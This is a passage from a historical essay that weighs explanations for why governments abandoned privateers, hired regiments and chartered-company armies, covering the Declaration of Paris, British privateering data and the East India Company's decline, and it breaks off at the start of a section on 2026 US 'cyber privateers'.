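The Spanish-American War lasted less than four months, and Spain might have turned to privateers in a longer one. Still, its decision not to use them is good evidence that the opinion of other governments could restrain a weak naval power with military reasons to use privateers. It is evidence of delegitimation, the change by which states come to treat an accepted practice as improper. But much of the disapproval Spain feared developed after 1856, so it cannot explain why governments agreed to the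 ban.

### American ambitions and naval rivals

In *The De-Privatization of American Warfare* (2007), the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo connects the end of American privateering to a change in the country's naval goals. Privateers had allowed the United States to threaten a great power without keeping a large navy in peacetime. Late in the nineteenth century, its leaders wanted to project power abroad, so they built a permanent battle fleet.

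Wagner's account of the navy supports this. From the 1880s, the United States acquired modern steel warships, an intelligence office and a college for naval officers. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the navy's most influential strategist, argued that a country ruins its enemy's trade by controlling the sea with a great fleet rather than by capturing individual ships. Privateers could raise insurance rates and seize cargoes, but they could not blockade Cuba or protect an army on its way there.

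In Parrillo's account, the United States had acquired aims that raiding trade could not achieve. Unlike the obsolescence explanation, this does not require privateers to have become worse at raiding. The last American privateers sailed in the War of 1812, and the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025) notes that Congress has not authorised a president to issue letters of marque since the Civil War. But the United States accepted the ban only in 1961, and then only by implication, when it ratified a United Nations convention that defined warships as vessels belonging to a state's naval forces.

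The economists Anderson and Gifford (1991), in *Privateering and the Private Production of Naval Power*, put more of the blame on navies. They argue that naval officials saw privateers as competitors for their budgets and role, and that this hostility helped bring about the legal ban. In their view, privateering was a cheap weapon that ended for political reasons, not because it had failed.

Some British evidence points in this direction. Sir James Graham, the minister in charge of the navy, compared privateering to the slave trade and said that letters of marque encouraged a "mercenary, violent, and lawless spirit". But merchants wanted the ban too, so here again some of the pressure came from society and not from other rulers. On 13 March 1854 the Liverpool Chamber of Commerce called on Britain to renounce privateering, and a member of Parliament raised the resolution in the Commons four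 days later.

In his letter to the queen, Palmerston based his argument on the navy's ability to replace privateers, not on any threat they posed to it. Rivalry between navies and privateers also fails to explain why the United States, which had a navy with its own interests, still defended privateering in 1856. Even if Anderson and Gifford are right that privateers were a bargain for the government that licensed them, Britain worried mainly about those that other governments might license. British merchants had also been losing interest in privateering as an investment.

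### How much accountability explains

The best maritime evidence for Thomson's accountability argument is the Armed Neutralities, two leagues of neutral states that threatened to defend their trade by force.

In 1780, after Britain had seized two Russian ships carrying hemp and flax and held them for a year, Catherine II of Russia declared that neutral ships could trade freely along the coasts of countries at war. Her declaration protected enemy goods on neutral ships unless they were contraband, and it did not count materials for building warships as contraband. Denmark, Sweden, Austria, Portugal, the Two Sicilies and the Dutch adopted the same principles, and the neutrals renewed this league in 1800. The following year, Russia gave up its claim that a neutral ship protects enemy goods, and Britain accepted that privateers could not search neutral ships sailing under naval escort.

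The Armed Neutralities show that neutral states could put serious pressure on Britain. But apart from the rule on escorted ships, their demands concerned what Britain captured, not whether a privateer or a warship captured it. Much of the trouble came from official policy. In 1758 Britain announced that neutrals could not take up trade with French colonies if France had barred them from that trade in peacetime. Yeneroğlu and Budak report that British privateers had brought in 153 French and 35 neutral ships before the announcement, and that they brought in 128 French and 130 neutral ships in 1758. Stricter discipline would not have solved this problem, because the captains were applying their government's rule.

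The Declaration of Paris met the neutrals' main demand by protecting enemy goods on neutral ships. It could have done this without banning privateers, since the American treaties had protected such goods without a ban. Neutral pressure therefore explains Britain's concession on enemy goods much better than it explains the ban that Britain received in return.

Britain also had little privateering of its own to answer for in 1856, because it had not used privateers for forty years. It may have wanted to avoid future disputes over its own privateers, but Palmerston's letter is about the harm that other countries' privateers could do to British trade.

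The Russian attempt to recruit Americans in 1854 is better evidence of a fear of entanglement. France planned to protest to Washington, and Britain supported the plan. If American citizens had attacked British ships under Russian commissions, Britain could have been drawn into a dispute with a country it was at peace with, the danger the prosecutor had described at Gideon Henfield's trial. But recruiting Americans would also have let Russia, which could not match the allied fleets, attack British trade worldwide. Britain had reason to fear both the dispute and the losses, and the episode cannot show which mattered more.

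Britain's conduct after the declaration is better evidence of its motives. Once Russia had signed, it could not lawfully commission American privateers in another war with Britain, whether or not the United States signed too. That would have been enough if Britain had feared only another Russian scheme. But Britain also tried to isolate the United States until it accepted the ban, which suggests that Britain was thinking about a war with the Americans themselves.

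Accountability had more influence on whether privateers could operate. On 2 January 1854, more than two years before the ban, Sweden and Denmark announced that they would keep privateers out of their ports in the coming war and admit captured ships only in cases of distress. Piggott shows that they presented this as a duty of strict neutrality. A government that let one side's privateers use its harbours could expect complaints from the other, as the United States had learned in 1793. European governments took similar precautions in the American Civil War, and Confederate privateers lost their foreign markets even though neither Britain nor France treated them as pirates. Britain sought the ban for its own advantage, but neutral governments trying to stay out of other countries' wars did much to make privateering unprofitable, even for states that had never given it up.

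## Tax revenue, trade and the cost of private force

A navy cost money even in peacetime, but a letter of marque cost a government almost nothing to issue. *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, 2015) describes privateering as part of a system that brought private resources into war at low cost to the state. A common explanation for the end of private force is that poor rulers licensed private persons because they could not pay for enough ships and soldiers of their own, and no longer needed to once growing revenue let them build permanent forces.

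The explanation depends on fiscal capacity, a state's ability to raise taxes and loans. A government might replace privateers, even if they were still useful, because it could now afford a fleet that followed orders.

### How governments learned to pay for war

In his 1985 essay *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly compared early European governments to protection rackets. Rulers needed money to fight their rivals. To collect it, they built tax offices and disarmed competitors at home, which left them better able to pay for the next war. In Thomson's summary of Tilly's work, rulers also had to bargain with their subjects, who supplied the means of war in exchange for property and political rights. Licensing private force let rulers avoid that bargain, since it brought them wealth and military power that did not depend on their subjects' consent.

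John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) describes how Britain became unusually good at paying for war after 1688. Parliament voted taxes regularly, a professional service collected many of them, and investors lent readily because future taxes secured the debt. By Brewer's figures, average tax revenue rose from about £3.6 million a year in the war of 1689–1697 to about £12 million during the American War of Independence. The national debt grew from about £17 million to more than £240 million.

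The naval historian Jan Glete describes a similar change at sea in *Warfare at Sea* (1999), which Mabee draws on. Central institutions took over from the private organisations that had conducted medieval war. Better guns and sailing ships also made capital more important to sea power and manpower less so, which favoured governments that could borrow. But Glete thought that protection at sea still depended on private investors, and on governments willing to shape their foreign policy around those investors' interests.

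France provides the best evidence for the fiscal explanation. In the early 1690s it had one of Europe's largest battle fleets, but its naval campaign achieved little and it could not easily afford to maintain the fleet. As Mabee recounts, France turned instead to raiding English and Dutch trade, following a plan the military engineer Vauban set out in 1695. The crown even lent royal warships to private investors. England, its rival in the same war, had better access to credit, so it kept its battle fleet and relied less on private raiders.

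### Britain could pay and kept licensing

The fiscal explanation does less well when applied to Britain over time. If tax revenue replaced private force, the number of licensed ships should have fallen as the navy grew. Hillmann and Gathmann give figures for both:

| War | Average number of men in the Royal Navy | Licensed British vessels | Licensed vessels relative to the merchant fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
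| 1689–1697 | 40,000 | 406 | 18% |
| 1702–1713 | 37,000 | 1,343 | 41% |
| 1739–1748 | 49,000 | 1,191 | 17% |
| 1756–1763 | 70,000 | 1,679 | 23% |
| 1775–1783 | 70,000 | 2,676 | 36% |
| 1793–1802 | 105,000 | 1,795 | 18% |
| 1803–1815 | 124,000 | 1,810 | 9% |

Britain's navy and its privateering grew together until 1783. Britain had far more revenue in the American war than in the 1690s and licensed more than six times as many vessels as privateers. The number then fell by a third, but Britain still licensed some 1,800 vessels in the war that ended in 1815, when its navy was three times as large as in the 1690s.

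A defender of the fiscal explanation could reply that these figures overstate how much Britain relied on private raiders. Some licensed vessels were private warships that made their money from captures, but others were merchant ships that carried cargo and took out a licence in case they met a weaker enemy. The registers do not distinguish consistently between them, so Hillmann and Gathmann use the historian David Starkey's method, which identifies private warships mainly by their large crews relative to their tonnage. On this measure, Britain had 805 private warships in the American war and only 175 in the war of 1803–1815. By then a licence also exempted a ship from sailing in convoy, and some owners may have wanted to reach a market before their competitors more than they wanted to hunt for prizes.

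Britain therefore came to depend much less on private warships. But shipowners lost interest even though the government still offered licences to those who met its conditions. The fiscal explanation is about what governments could afford, so it does not by itself explain why owners stopped raiding while it was still legal.

### Contractors inside state armies

The fiscal explanation also assumes that private and public forces were alternatives and that one replaced the other. David Parrott disputes this for armies in *The Business of War* (2012). During the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), commanders such as Albrecht von Wallenstein raised troops on credit and recovered the money largely by forcing payments from occupied territory. Parrott argues that these contractors' armies were often effective, although historians had often treated them as a poor substitute that weak rulers put up with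 until they could afford something better. He also argues that rulers later brought private investment under closer control without getting rid of it. Officers still put their own money into regiments, and merchants still supplied food and weapons.

If Parrott is right, a growing state army does not by itself show that private enterprise was disappearing. Britain, the model of a strong tax state, sold army commissions until 1871. Rulers first gained more say over how the troops were used, while much of the money still came from private sources.

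Leased regiments are even harder to explain this way, because they were never cheap. A privateer's owners paid for the ship and the crew's food, but a government that rented troops from a German prince had to pay for them itself, so more revenue let it rent more. Britain, among the best-funded states in Europe, hired nearly twice as many foreign soldiers for its war with France in 1793 as for the American war. It was richer still in 1854, when it hired foreign soldiers again. Poverty helps to explain why rulers such as the landgrave of Hesse-Cassel leased out their regiments, but it cannot explain why rich governments hired them or later stopped doing so.

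### Why merchants went back to trade

Hillmann and Gathmann study the decline of privateering from the merchants' side. They took every tenth entry from the Admiralty's records of letters of marque, for a sample of 2,483 cruises. They added the surviving prize court sentences, 1,080 valuations of captured ships and cargoes, and figures for British and French trade and for the size of the main navies. For Bristol, they could follow individual merchants and see whether each was trading, raiding or both.

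One argument concerns opportunity cost, which is what a merchant gave up by sending a ship raiding. In 1746 the twelve owners of the *Southwell*, a Bristol privateer with 24 guns and 200 men, spent £1,887 fitting her out for four months. The government also required a bond, which by the 1760s was £3,000 for a crew of 150 or more. If the ship caught nothing, the owners lost what they had spent and the profit the same money could have earned in trade. Raiding was therefore most attractive when the enemy had many merchant ships at sea and the owners' own trade was poor.

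After 1783 both conditions became less favourable to privateers. British trade grew quickly, while French trade collapsed during the revolution, largely because France lost its colonial trade. Britain's share of the two countries' combined trade rose from 45 percent in 1784 to more than 80 percent by the end of the century. British privateers took 49 prizes per hundred licensed vessels in the American war, 12 in the war of 1793–1802 and 10 in the one after that. The prizes were also worth less. The 2010 draft of the article gives inconsistent figures for an owner's expected revenue, but all of them show a fall of about nine-tenths between the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars. Meanwhile, costs rose, and seamen's wages more than doubled.

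To separate these influences, Hillmann and Gathmann compared the number of licensed vessels each year with the value of British and French trade and the size of the navies, allowing for long-term trends and the number of licensed vessels in the previous year. More French trade went with more privateers, because there was more to capture. A rise in British trade of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation over the period, went with about 47 percent fewer licences a year. A larger Royal Navy also went with fewer privateers, which gives some support to the idea that the navy crowded them out.

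The draft attributes 54 percent of the decline after 1783 to changes in trade and 16 percent to the growth of the navy. These percentages are unreliable because the calculation multiplies each estimated effect by the change in trade or in the navy but does not divide the result by the size of the decline. Their ratio is more useful. By these estimates, trade had about three and a half times as much effect as the navy.

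The behavior of Bristol's merchants fits the argument. Of the leading merchants who began trading before 1780, 83 percent also invested in privateers, compared with 60 percent of those who began later, though the later group had only fifteen merchants. Among Bristol's slave traders, a much larger group, the share fell similarly, from 44 to 28 percent. Two-thirds of the leading merchants who had invested in privateers stopped doing so before they stopped trading.

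In the busiest years privateers employed between 11 and 14 percent of British seafarers, which left fewer for the navy. The navy might also have ended privateering by taking these men, but its demand for sailors did not grow faster than the supply. It had 1.7 men for every seaman on a merchant ship or privateer during the American war, almost two in the 1790s, and only 1.1 in the war of 1803–1815.

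However, trade and naval power are hard to separate completely. Using records of slave voyages, Hillmann and Gathmann found that after 1784 enemies captured fewer British slave ships when the Royal Navy was larger. Losses to storms and other natural causes did not change, which makes it more likely that naval protection was responsible. Taxes paid for the navy, the navy made trade safer, and safer trade gave merchants a reason to stop raiding. Some of the effect of trade was therefore an indirect effect of state revenue. In the published article, Hillmann and Gathmann weigh the two more evenly than the draft's numbers suggest, concluding that the decline "had as much to do with an expanding maritime economy" as with British naval power.

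The study is limited as evidence about why states gave up private force because it covers only one country and ends in 1815, forty-one years before the ban. Most of the decline also came after 1783, when the French Revolution was changing trade, navies and the list of Britain's enemies at once. The study explains why few British merchants would have objected to a ban by then, but not why their government wanted one.

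On average, British privateers captured about a fifth of French merchant ships in the wars between 1689 and 1783, which weakens the idea that privateers stopped being useful to the state before merchants lost interest in them. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the port of Nantes always accounted for a tenth of the French fleet.

### Raiding and mercantilism

Mabee thinks the reasons for private raiding lay in the wider economy. Governments in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries followed mercantilism, the doctrine that a country grows rich by exporting more than it imports. Mercantilists thought world trade was more or less fixed, so one country could gain only at another's expense. Raiding was therefore part of economic policy as well as a method of war. A privateer who brought a French sugar ship into Bristol made Britain richer and France poorer, and mercantilists counted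 both as gains for Britain.

Merchants could arm their own ships, pay others to guard them, or buy off the North African states whose corsairs threatened them. Those who got protection cheaply had an advantage over foreign competitors. The guns and crews that protected one merchant's cargo could also capture another's, so private defence and private raiding were closely connected.

This connection weakened as navies took over protection. The historian Anne Pérotin-Dumon, whom Mabee quotes, describes merchants giving up their weapons and letting the state regulate and tax their business in return for protection. This resembles Tilly's bargain between rulers and subjects, and it explains how merchants benefited from the taxes that paid for the navy. The change was slow, and around 1708 Parliament was still encouraging more privateers even as it strengthened naval protection for merchant ships.

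The dates make it unlikely that the decline of mercantilism caused the decline of British privateering. Britain and Napoleonic France were trying to ruin each other's trade while British merchants were abandoning private warships. The Navigation Acts, which reserved much of the empire's trade for British ships, remained in force until 1849. Mercantilism may better explain why privateering flourished for so long than why it ended.

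The 1856 ban did not end attacks on enemy trade, because Britain insisted on keeping its navy's right to capture enemy merchant ships. Governments still saw a benefit in raiding, but they no longer let private investors do it for them. Mabee's account explains the demand for raiding well, but not why states took it over.

### What a state could control and what it chose to control

Thomson accepts that a shortage of revenue was one reason rulers began to license private force. But she argues that growing capacity explains only how much a state could control, and that "it does not account for the expanding range of activities" states decided to control. A government with a large navy could stop using privateers, keep them as a supplement, or license more of them, as Britain did for most of the eighteenth century.

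Laws on foreign enlistment support Thomson's reply. A government spent nothing when a citizen joined another country's army, so it had no financial reason to stop him, however rich it became. The United States passed its law in 1794, when it had almost no navy and a very small army. If states took control of private violence only once they could afford forces of their own, the United States should have been one of the last to act.

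Thomson's own account of the filibusters is less favourable to the reply. Filibusters were private adventurers who led armed expeditions from the United States against neighbouring territories. The 1794 act made these expeditions a crime, but they continued until about 1860, and one leader, William Walker, ruled Nicaragua for eighteen months. Local officials obstructed the federal government, and juries would not convict. Among the American causes of the filibusters' decline, Thomson puts most weight on the growth of federal power, which the Civil War greatly increased, so her explanation depends on state capacity. She admits that nobody can know whether the government could have stopped the filibusters earlier if it had really tried.

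Capacity can also influence what a government chooses. When the United States refused to give up privateers in 1856, it argued that its small navy could not replace them. A ruler who has no other way to fight at sea will tolerate many foreign complaints about privateers, but the same complaints may persuade him to give them up once he can pay for a fleet.

### A worked illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how revenue and liability can lead to the same decision. Suppose a ruler can get the same military result from a public fleet that costs the treasury £100,000 or from privateers who cost it £20,000 to license and supervise. Licensing saves the treasury £80,000.

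That saving is worth more when money is harder to raise. In a state with poor credit and few tax collectors, raising £1 might cost the country £2 once interest, collection and resistance to the tax are included. With good credit, it might cost £1.20. Licensing also creates a liability, because foreign governments retaliate for what the privateers do. Suppose this harm falls on the ruler's merchants and lenders, as it did when Frederick II seized the Silesian loan, so the treasury does not have to raise money for it.

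| Situation | Cost of raising £1 | Total cost of the public fleet | Cost of supervising privateers | Harm from retaliation | Total cost of licensing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £2.00 | £200,000 | £40,000 | £100,000 | £140,000 | Licensing |
| Only revenue improves | £1.20 | £120,000 | £24,000 | £100,000 | £124,000 | Public fleet |
| Only liability grows | £2.00 | £200,000 | £40,000 | £180,000 | £220,000 | Public fleet |
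| Both change, but by less | £1.50 | £150,000 | £30,000 | £130,000 | £160,000 | Public fleet |

The ruler licenses privateers as long as the £80,000 saved, multiplied by the cost of raising £1, exceeds the harm from retaliation. At the start, raising £1 costs £2, so the saving is worth £160,000, while the harm is £100,000. Stronger retaliation can reverse the decision on its own, and so can better credit, which lowers the cost of raising money.

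In the last row, neither change would have been enough alone. If only the cost of raising money had fallen, to £1.50, the saving would still have been worth £120,000, more than the £100,000 of harm. If only the harm had risen, to £130,000, it would still have been less than the £160,000 saving. Because the decision took both changes, it would make little sense to ask whether revenue or accountability "really" caused it.

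The calculation assumes that privateers and a fleet achieve the same thing, although only a fleet could blockade a port. It also leaves out the sailors whom privateers drew away from the navy, and it assumes that enough merchants will want to fit out private warships. If few do, as in Britain after 1793, the ruler may have to pay for a fleet even when licensing would be cheaper.

The two motives predict different behaviour afterwards. A ruler who stopped licensing only because public force had become affordable should start again when money runs short, while one who stopped because of the liability should hesitate even then, as Spain did in 1898. A ruler who merely wanted to save money could stop issuing licences without an announcement or a treaty, as Britain and France had in effect done after 1815. A treaty was useful only for stopping other governments from issuing licences too.

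## Why governments took power back from the chartered companies

Governments took power back from the companies one at a time over more than a century, usually when a company was in debt, needed its charter renewed or held land that another state might take. No treaty banned companies from keeping armies, and Thomson describes no general law against it.

The chartered companies are a hard case for every explanation so far. They fought wars without permission from the early seventeenth century, so a government that wanted to avoid foreign quarrels had reason to act long before 1800. Britain could pay for large forces of its own well before it took over the East India Company's army in 1858. Nationalism also explains little, because most of the company's soldiers were Indian.

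### Company wars in peacetime

Charters commonly barred companies from making war on Christian rulers without permission, but Thomson gives several examples of companies that did. In 1622 the English East India Company helped the shah of Persia capture Hormuz, a Portuguese stronghold at the entrance to the Persian Gulf. More than a thousand men died on the winning side alone. England and Portugal were at peace, so the English government had to decide whether the company had committed piracy. The company paid the king and the lord high admiral £10,000 each as their share of the prizes, and received control of the Persian trade.

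The Dutch East India Company openly disagreed with its government about peace. Its directors opposed a truce with Portugal because the company had grown rich by fighting the Portuguese, and its forces kept attacking them for a year after the truce of 1641. In 1644 the directors told the Dutch assembly that the company's forts in Asia were private property, which its merchants could sell even to the king of Spain.

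Other governments sometimes demanded redress for this violence. In 1682 a French expedition attacked a Hudson's Bay Company post in peacetime, and after protests in England the French king disowned the attack and promised compensation. After a Dutch governor executed ten Englishmen on the island of Amboina in the 1620s for allegedly plotting to seize his fort, their families received no compensation until 1654.

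The longest of these peacetime conflicts was in southern India. From 1749 to 1754 the English and French companies fought there in support of rival candidates for two governorships, while Britain and France were at peace in Europe. The directors of both companies ended the fighting because it cost too much.

These wars are weak evidence that companies dragged their governments into war. The fighting in India did not bring Britain and France to war in 1754, and the companies' next war began in 1756, when the Seven Years' War broke out in Europe. Sometimes governments drew companies into war. When Britain and France went to war in 1744, both companies tried to keep the peace in Asia, but naval commanders on both sides had orders to fight and wanted prize money.

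Companies also used force against their own side. In Canada the Hudson's Bay Company and its British rival, the North West Company, raised armed parties against each other until they merged in 1821. The Hudson's Bay Company had fired across the bows of Royal Navy ships in 1741, but it kept its charter. In 1749 its opponents complained that it had not searched for the Northwest Passage. After the East India Company forced the government to hand over Pondichéry in 1761, the two agreed that the company would receive any land that government forces captured and repay the cost. The government was more worried about the expense than about the company's defiance.

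### How the East India Company lost its powers

The government's long effort to control the East India Company began with a dispute over taxes. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The directors argued that this income was separate from their trading profits and that the British government had no right to a share. Parliament was concerned about how much the government had spent helping the company in its wars, and a Commons committee began an inquiry in 1766. Critics said that British subjects could acquire sovereignty only for the nation, while the company's defenders replied that it held its territory as a tenant of the emperor. Parliament did not settle the question, and in 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year.

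Wars, corruption and the loss of American tea sales to Dutch smugglers brought the East India Company close to bankruptcy, and in 1773 it borrowed £1.4 million from the government. In return, Parliament imposed stricter oversight and made Warren Hastings, a company official, governor-general. It also resolved that the company's civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". But the prime minister, Lord North, did not press the question of who owned Bengal, and he kept the company's monopoly in place because it was the main way to bring Indian revenue to Britain.

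The next dispute was about who controlled Hastings. In 1782 Parliament asked the directors to remove him for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler, the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October because he was winning a war against the Marathas, a powerful Indian confederacy. The directors themselves had little control over him, since a letter took about five months to reach India. When they told him not to interfere in disputes between Indian powers, he replied that the emperor was not one because his authority was too fragile.

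Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control with six members from the Privy Council. The board supervised the company's civil and military government but not its trade, and it could send orders to India in the company's name. The act also forbade the company to pursue conquest. The House of Commons later impeached Hastings, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

From 1784 the company still owned its army, but the government had the final say, at least in law, on how the company used it. The company went on to conquer much more of India, so government control did not mean less war.

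When the company's charter came up for renewal in 1813, Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India but let it keep its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. In the same act, Parliament asserted the "undoubted sovereignty" of the Crown over the company's territories. In 1833 Parliament ended the remaining monopoly and told the company to close down its commercial business. The company governed India on Britain's behalf for the next twenty-five years.

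In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. The following year Parliament transferred the company's territory, governing powers and army to the Crown. The revolt discredited the company as a ruler, but the government had already supervised its rule for more than seventy years, so taking direct control was a much smaller step than it would have been in 1773.

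### Who was sovereign in India?

Thomson finds that the companies that survived into the nineteenth century became a problem because their territorial claims complicated settlements between European powers, "not because they exercised violence."

The East India Company ruled on four legal bases. It held Bombay under the English Crown, which had received the island from Portugal. It governed Madras by grant from Indian rulers, to whom it paid revenue. In the Carnatic an Indian prince was legally sovereign but kept his throne only as long as the company allowed. The company had taken Bengal by force.

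British diplomats could not easily say which of these lands belonged to Britain. In 1786 Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, complained that the arrangement caused difficulties "in all negotiations with foreign nations". The peace treaties of 1763, 1783 and 1802 all avoided the question. France and the Netherlands did not recognise British sovereignty in India by treaty until 1814, after the defeat of Napoleon.

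The company had benefited from this ambiguity. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) quotes advice to the directors from Robert Clive, who had conquered Bengal for the company. Clive wanted to keep an Indian prince as the nominal ruler of Bengal, because other Europeans might otherwise take offence and refuse to recognise the company's authority. This was plausible deniability again, but this time the company used it, to protect its revenue.

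Thomson's explanation fits the treaties of 1814 well but is less convincing for the rest of the company's decline. Three earlier treaties had avoided the question of sovereignty, so the uncertainty was inconvenient but did not prevent peace. Parliament had imposed the Board of Control thirty years before France and the Netherlands recognised British sovereignty. The treaties did not end private force in India, since the company kept its army for another forty-four years.

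Thomson goes further and says that Britain ended the company "in response to threats and demands from weaker states". Her own account of the company's decline does not support this. It describes the difficulties British negotiators faced and the eventual recognition of British rule, but no French or Dutch demand that Britain abolish the company.

### A challenge from within Britain

Srivastava offers a domestic explanation, based on the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. It argues that the company came to see its authority as its own right instead of a privilege granted by the Crown or Parliament. Politicians could tolerate the company's use of delegated powers until it claimed to be sovereign itself.

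In 1698, when Parliament was considering a rival company, the directors of the existing company defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1773 they spoke only of rights. Hastings argued more boldly that the company's rights over Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any act of Parliament.

The minutes also partly support Thomson. Between 1750 and 1775 the directors discussed sovereignty more around the time of peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies. But they discussed it most in 1773, when Parliament was trying to regulate them.

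It is harder to show that these claims caused Parliament to act. The directors still relied on their charter in 1773, and any company might invoke its rights when a government tried to control its business. Parliament also had simpler reasons to intervene. It wanted a share of the taxes in 1767 and was lending the company a large sum in 1773. Srivastava's argument is stronger for 1784 and for Hastings's trial. By then Parliament had found that it could not remove a governor-general during a war, and Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, read Hastings's claims about Benares aloud as evidence against him.

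### The cost of ruling

The political scientists Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), describe the companies as "company-states", businesses run for profit that also had a state's powers of war and government. In a related article, *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (2020), they argue that the companies declined mainly because ruling large territories cost more than it earned and because European states became better at governing distant lands themselves.

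For about 150 years, distance had protected the most successful companies from the worst of Europe's wars, and strong local empires had often kept order around their trading posts. After 1750, European wars spread across the world while the Mughal empire was breaking up. The companies needed larger armies and came to depend on taxing the people they ruled, but conquest cost more than the new taxes brought in.

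The Dutch East India Company fits this account best. For most of the eighteenth century it spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade. Thomson also blames corruption among its employees and the decline of its trade within Asia. It was bankrupt by the end of the century, and the Dutch state took over its possessions and debts.

The Dutch West India Company had failed much earlier because of its war with Portugal for Brazil. It needed government subsidies from 1631, and it gave up its claims in Brazil for eight million guilders under a peace treaty of 1661. It went bankrupt in 1674, but Phillips and Sharman show that it started again with new capital, lived off the slave trade and lasted until 1792. Thomson is therefore mistaken in treating the 1661 treaty as the end of the company.

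The French companies had less independence to lose. French kings promised investors that they would control the management and that their money would be safe, but broke both promises. Shares were so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying fines. In 1754 the French government could simply make its company accept large concessions to the English.

But a review of the book in the history journal Connections argues that Phillips and Sharman dismiss the French too quickly. The French company began building an army and taking territory in India before the English one did, and the English company copied it. If so, competition with a company that the French state controlled helped push the East India Company into the expensive wars that made it dependent on Parliament.

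Rising costs explain why companies needed help, but not how governments responded. The British government rescued its East India Company in 1773 and left it in charge of Bengal, while the Dutch state took over its own bankrupt company two decades later. Improved administration is a poor explanation for the early British measures, because Phillips and Sharman date most of the improvement in colonial government to the nineteenth century, when the Board of Control already existed. It is a much better explanation for the takeover of 1858.

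### Merchants who wanted the trade

Other merchants had opposed the companies from the beginning because they wanted a share of the trade, but they seldom objected to the armies. In England they found allies in Parliament, which disliked monopolies because the Crown could sell them to raise money without Parliament's consent.

Dutch critics had much less influence. The Dutch East India Company had admitted every important merchant in the trade, and many of its directors also held public office. A pamphlet of 1622 complained that shareholders who appealed to the town magistrates, the admiralties or the national assembly found the directors sitting on those bodies too. This helps explain why the Dutch company kept its monopoly until it went bankrupt, while the English one lost its monopoly in stages.

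The free traders' success shows that the East India Company's army mattered little to Parliament. In 1833 Parliament ended the company's remaining trade but let it keep its army, whereas a government that mainly objected to private force would have taken the army and left the trade.

### The Hudson's Bay Company and the United States

The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its powers because it had too little force. It claimed about a twelfth of the world's land, but only around 13,000 white settlers lived there in the 1860s, according to the review of *Outsourcing Empire* in the London Review of Books. The company had discouraged settlement because settlers were bad for the fur trade.

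After the American Civil War, British and Canadian politicians feared that the United States would move into this territory. In 1866 the Fenians, Irish nationalists based in the United States, attacked Canada, hoping to free Ireland from British rule. Neither the company nor Canada could defend the western lands, and Britain did not want to pay to defend them.

In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to give up its territory and powers of government for £300,000 and a twentieth of the land later opened for settlement. Canada paid with a loan that Britain guaranteed, and it took over the territory in 1870. The company kept its trading posts and was glad to be rid of the Red River settlement, which cost it money to govern.

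Thomson counts this as another case where rivalry between states determined what happened to a company, and the evidence supports her. But accountability played little part, because the United States was not demanding that Britain answer for the company's violence. Growing state capacity is not a good explanation either, because Britain wanted to reduce its military commitments in North America and arranged for Canada to take responsibility.

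### Which explanation fits which step

| Step | What prompted it | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment, 1767 | The company's new income from Bengal | The government's wish for revenue |
| Loan and closer oversight, 1773 | The company's near-bankruptcy | The cost of ruling |
| Board of Control, 1784 | The dispute over Hastings | Loss of control |
| End of the monopolies, 1813 and 1833 | Pressure from other merchants | Free trade |
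| Claim of sovereignty and its recognition, 1813–1814 | Unclear title to the company's lands | Settlements between European powers |
| Transfer to the Crown, 1858 | The revolt of 1857 | Failure of company rule, once the state could replace it |
| End of the Dutch East India Company, 1790s | Bankruptcy | The cost of ruling |
| Surrender of the Hudson's Bay lands, 1869–1870 | Fear of American expansion | Rivalry between states |

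Foreign complaints about company violence do not explain any of these steps. Accountability fits only in the broader sense that a government that claims a territory accepts that it must answer for what happens there. Britain accepted this responsibility for India in 1813 and 1814, after it had taken charge of the company's policy for other reasons.

### Did governments fear private power?

Thomson finds little sign that governments disarmed company armies because they saw them as rivals and wanted to protect themselves, and calls the state's "lack of fear of the growth of private power" remarkable. Such a motive would fit the argument of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that sovereignty cannot be divided. Parliament kept renewing the East India Company's charter while the Company's army grew, reaching a quarter of a million men by 1815 according to the London Review of Books.

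Rulers were able to act against chartered companies. James I revoked the Virginia Company's charter in 1624, eighteen years after granting it, because he was worried about how the company wanted to govern rather than about its weapons. Its leaders had drafted a constitution for the colony that was far more liberal than England's, and its members had rejected the king's candidates for treasurer.

Some people did warn about the East India Company's power. Srivastava describes a 1683–1684 case in which the company sued Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had planned a trading voyage to Asia without its permission. His lawyers argued that its powers changed the English constitution and made it "a sort of republic", but the court ruled for the company. In the early nineteenth century, Parliament complained that such a body would endanger "the stability of the state" if its wealth were not so far away.

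That complaint is evidence against Thomson's finding, since it shows that politicians had considered the danger. But it also suggests that they did not act because an army in Bengal could not easily threaten London. The company was also weak in Britain, where it needed Parliament to renew its charter and lend it money. In the Netherlands, the politicians who might have feared the Dutch company were often its directors. The governments' lack of fear is therefore poor evidence of how they would have treated an equally powerful private army at home.

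In the late nineteenth century, Germany even chartered new companies with powers of government in Africa and New Guinea, and Britain did the same in Africa. Connections notes that by this time states wanted private investors to pay for colonies but were unwilling to share their powers of war and diplomacy. Phillips and Sharman find that some of the new companies collapsed within a few years and others survived at a loss. They conclude that governing through companies had become impractical but not unthinkable.

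## Private hacking under US government authority in 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that allows private American companies to break into and disable the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Journalists soon called the companies "cyber privateers". The United States had not sent out privateers since the War of 1812, so the programme tests whether the old reasons for giving up private force still influence a government. It does so only partly, because shutting down a server is a much milder act than capturing a ship.

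### Who takes part and who approves

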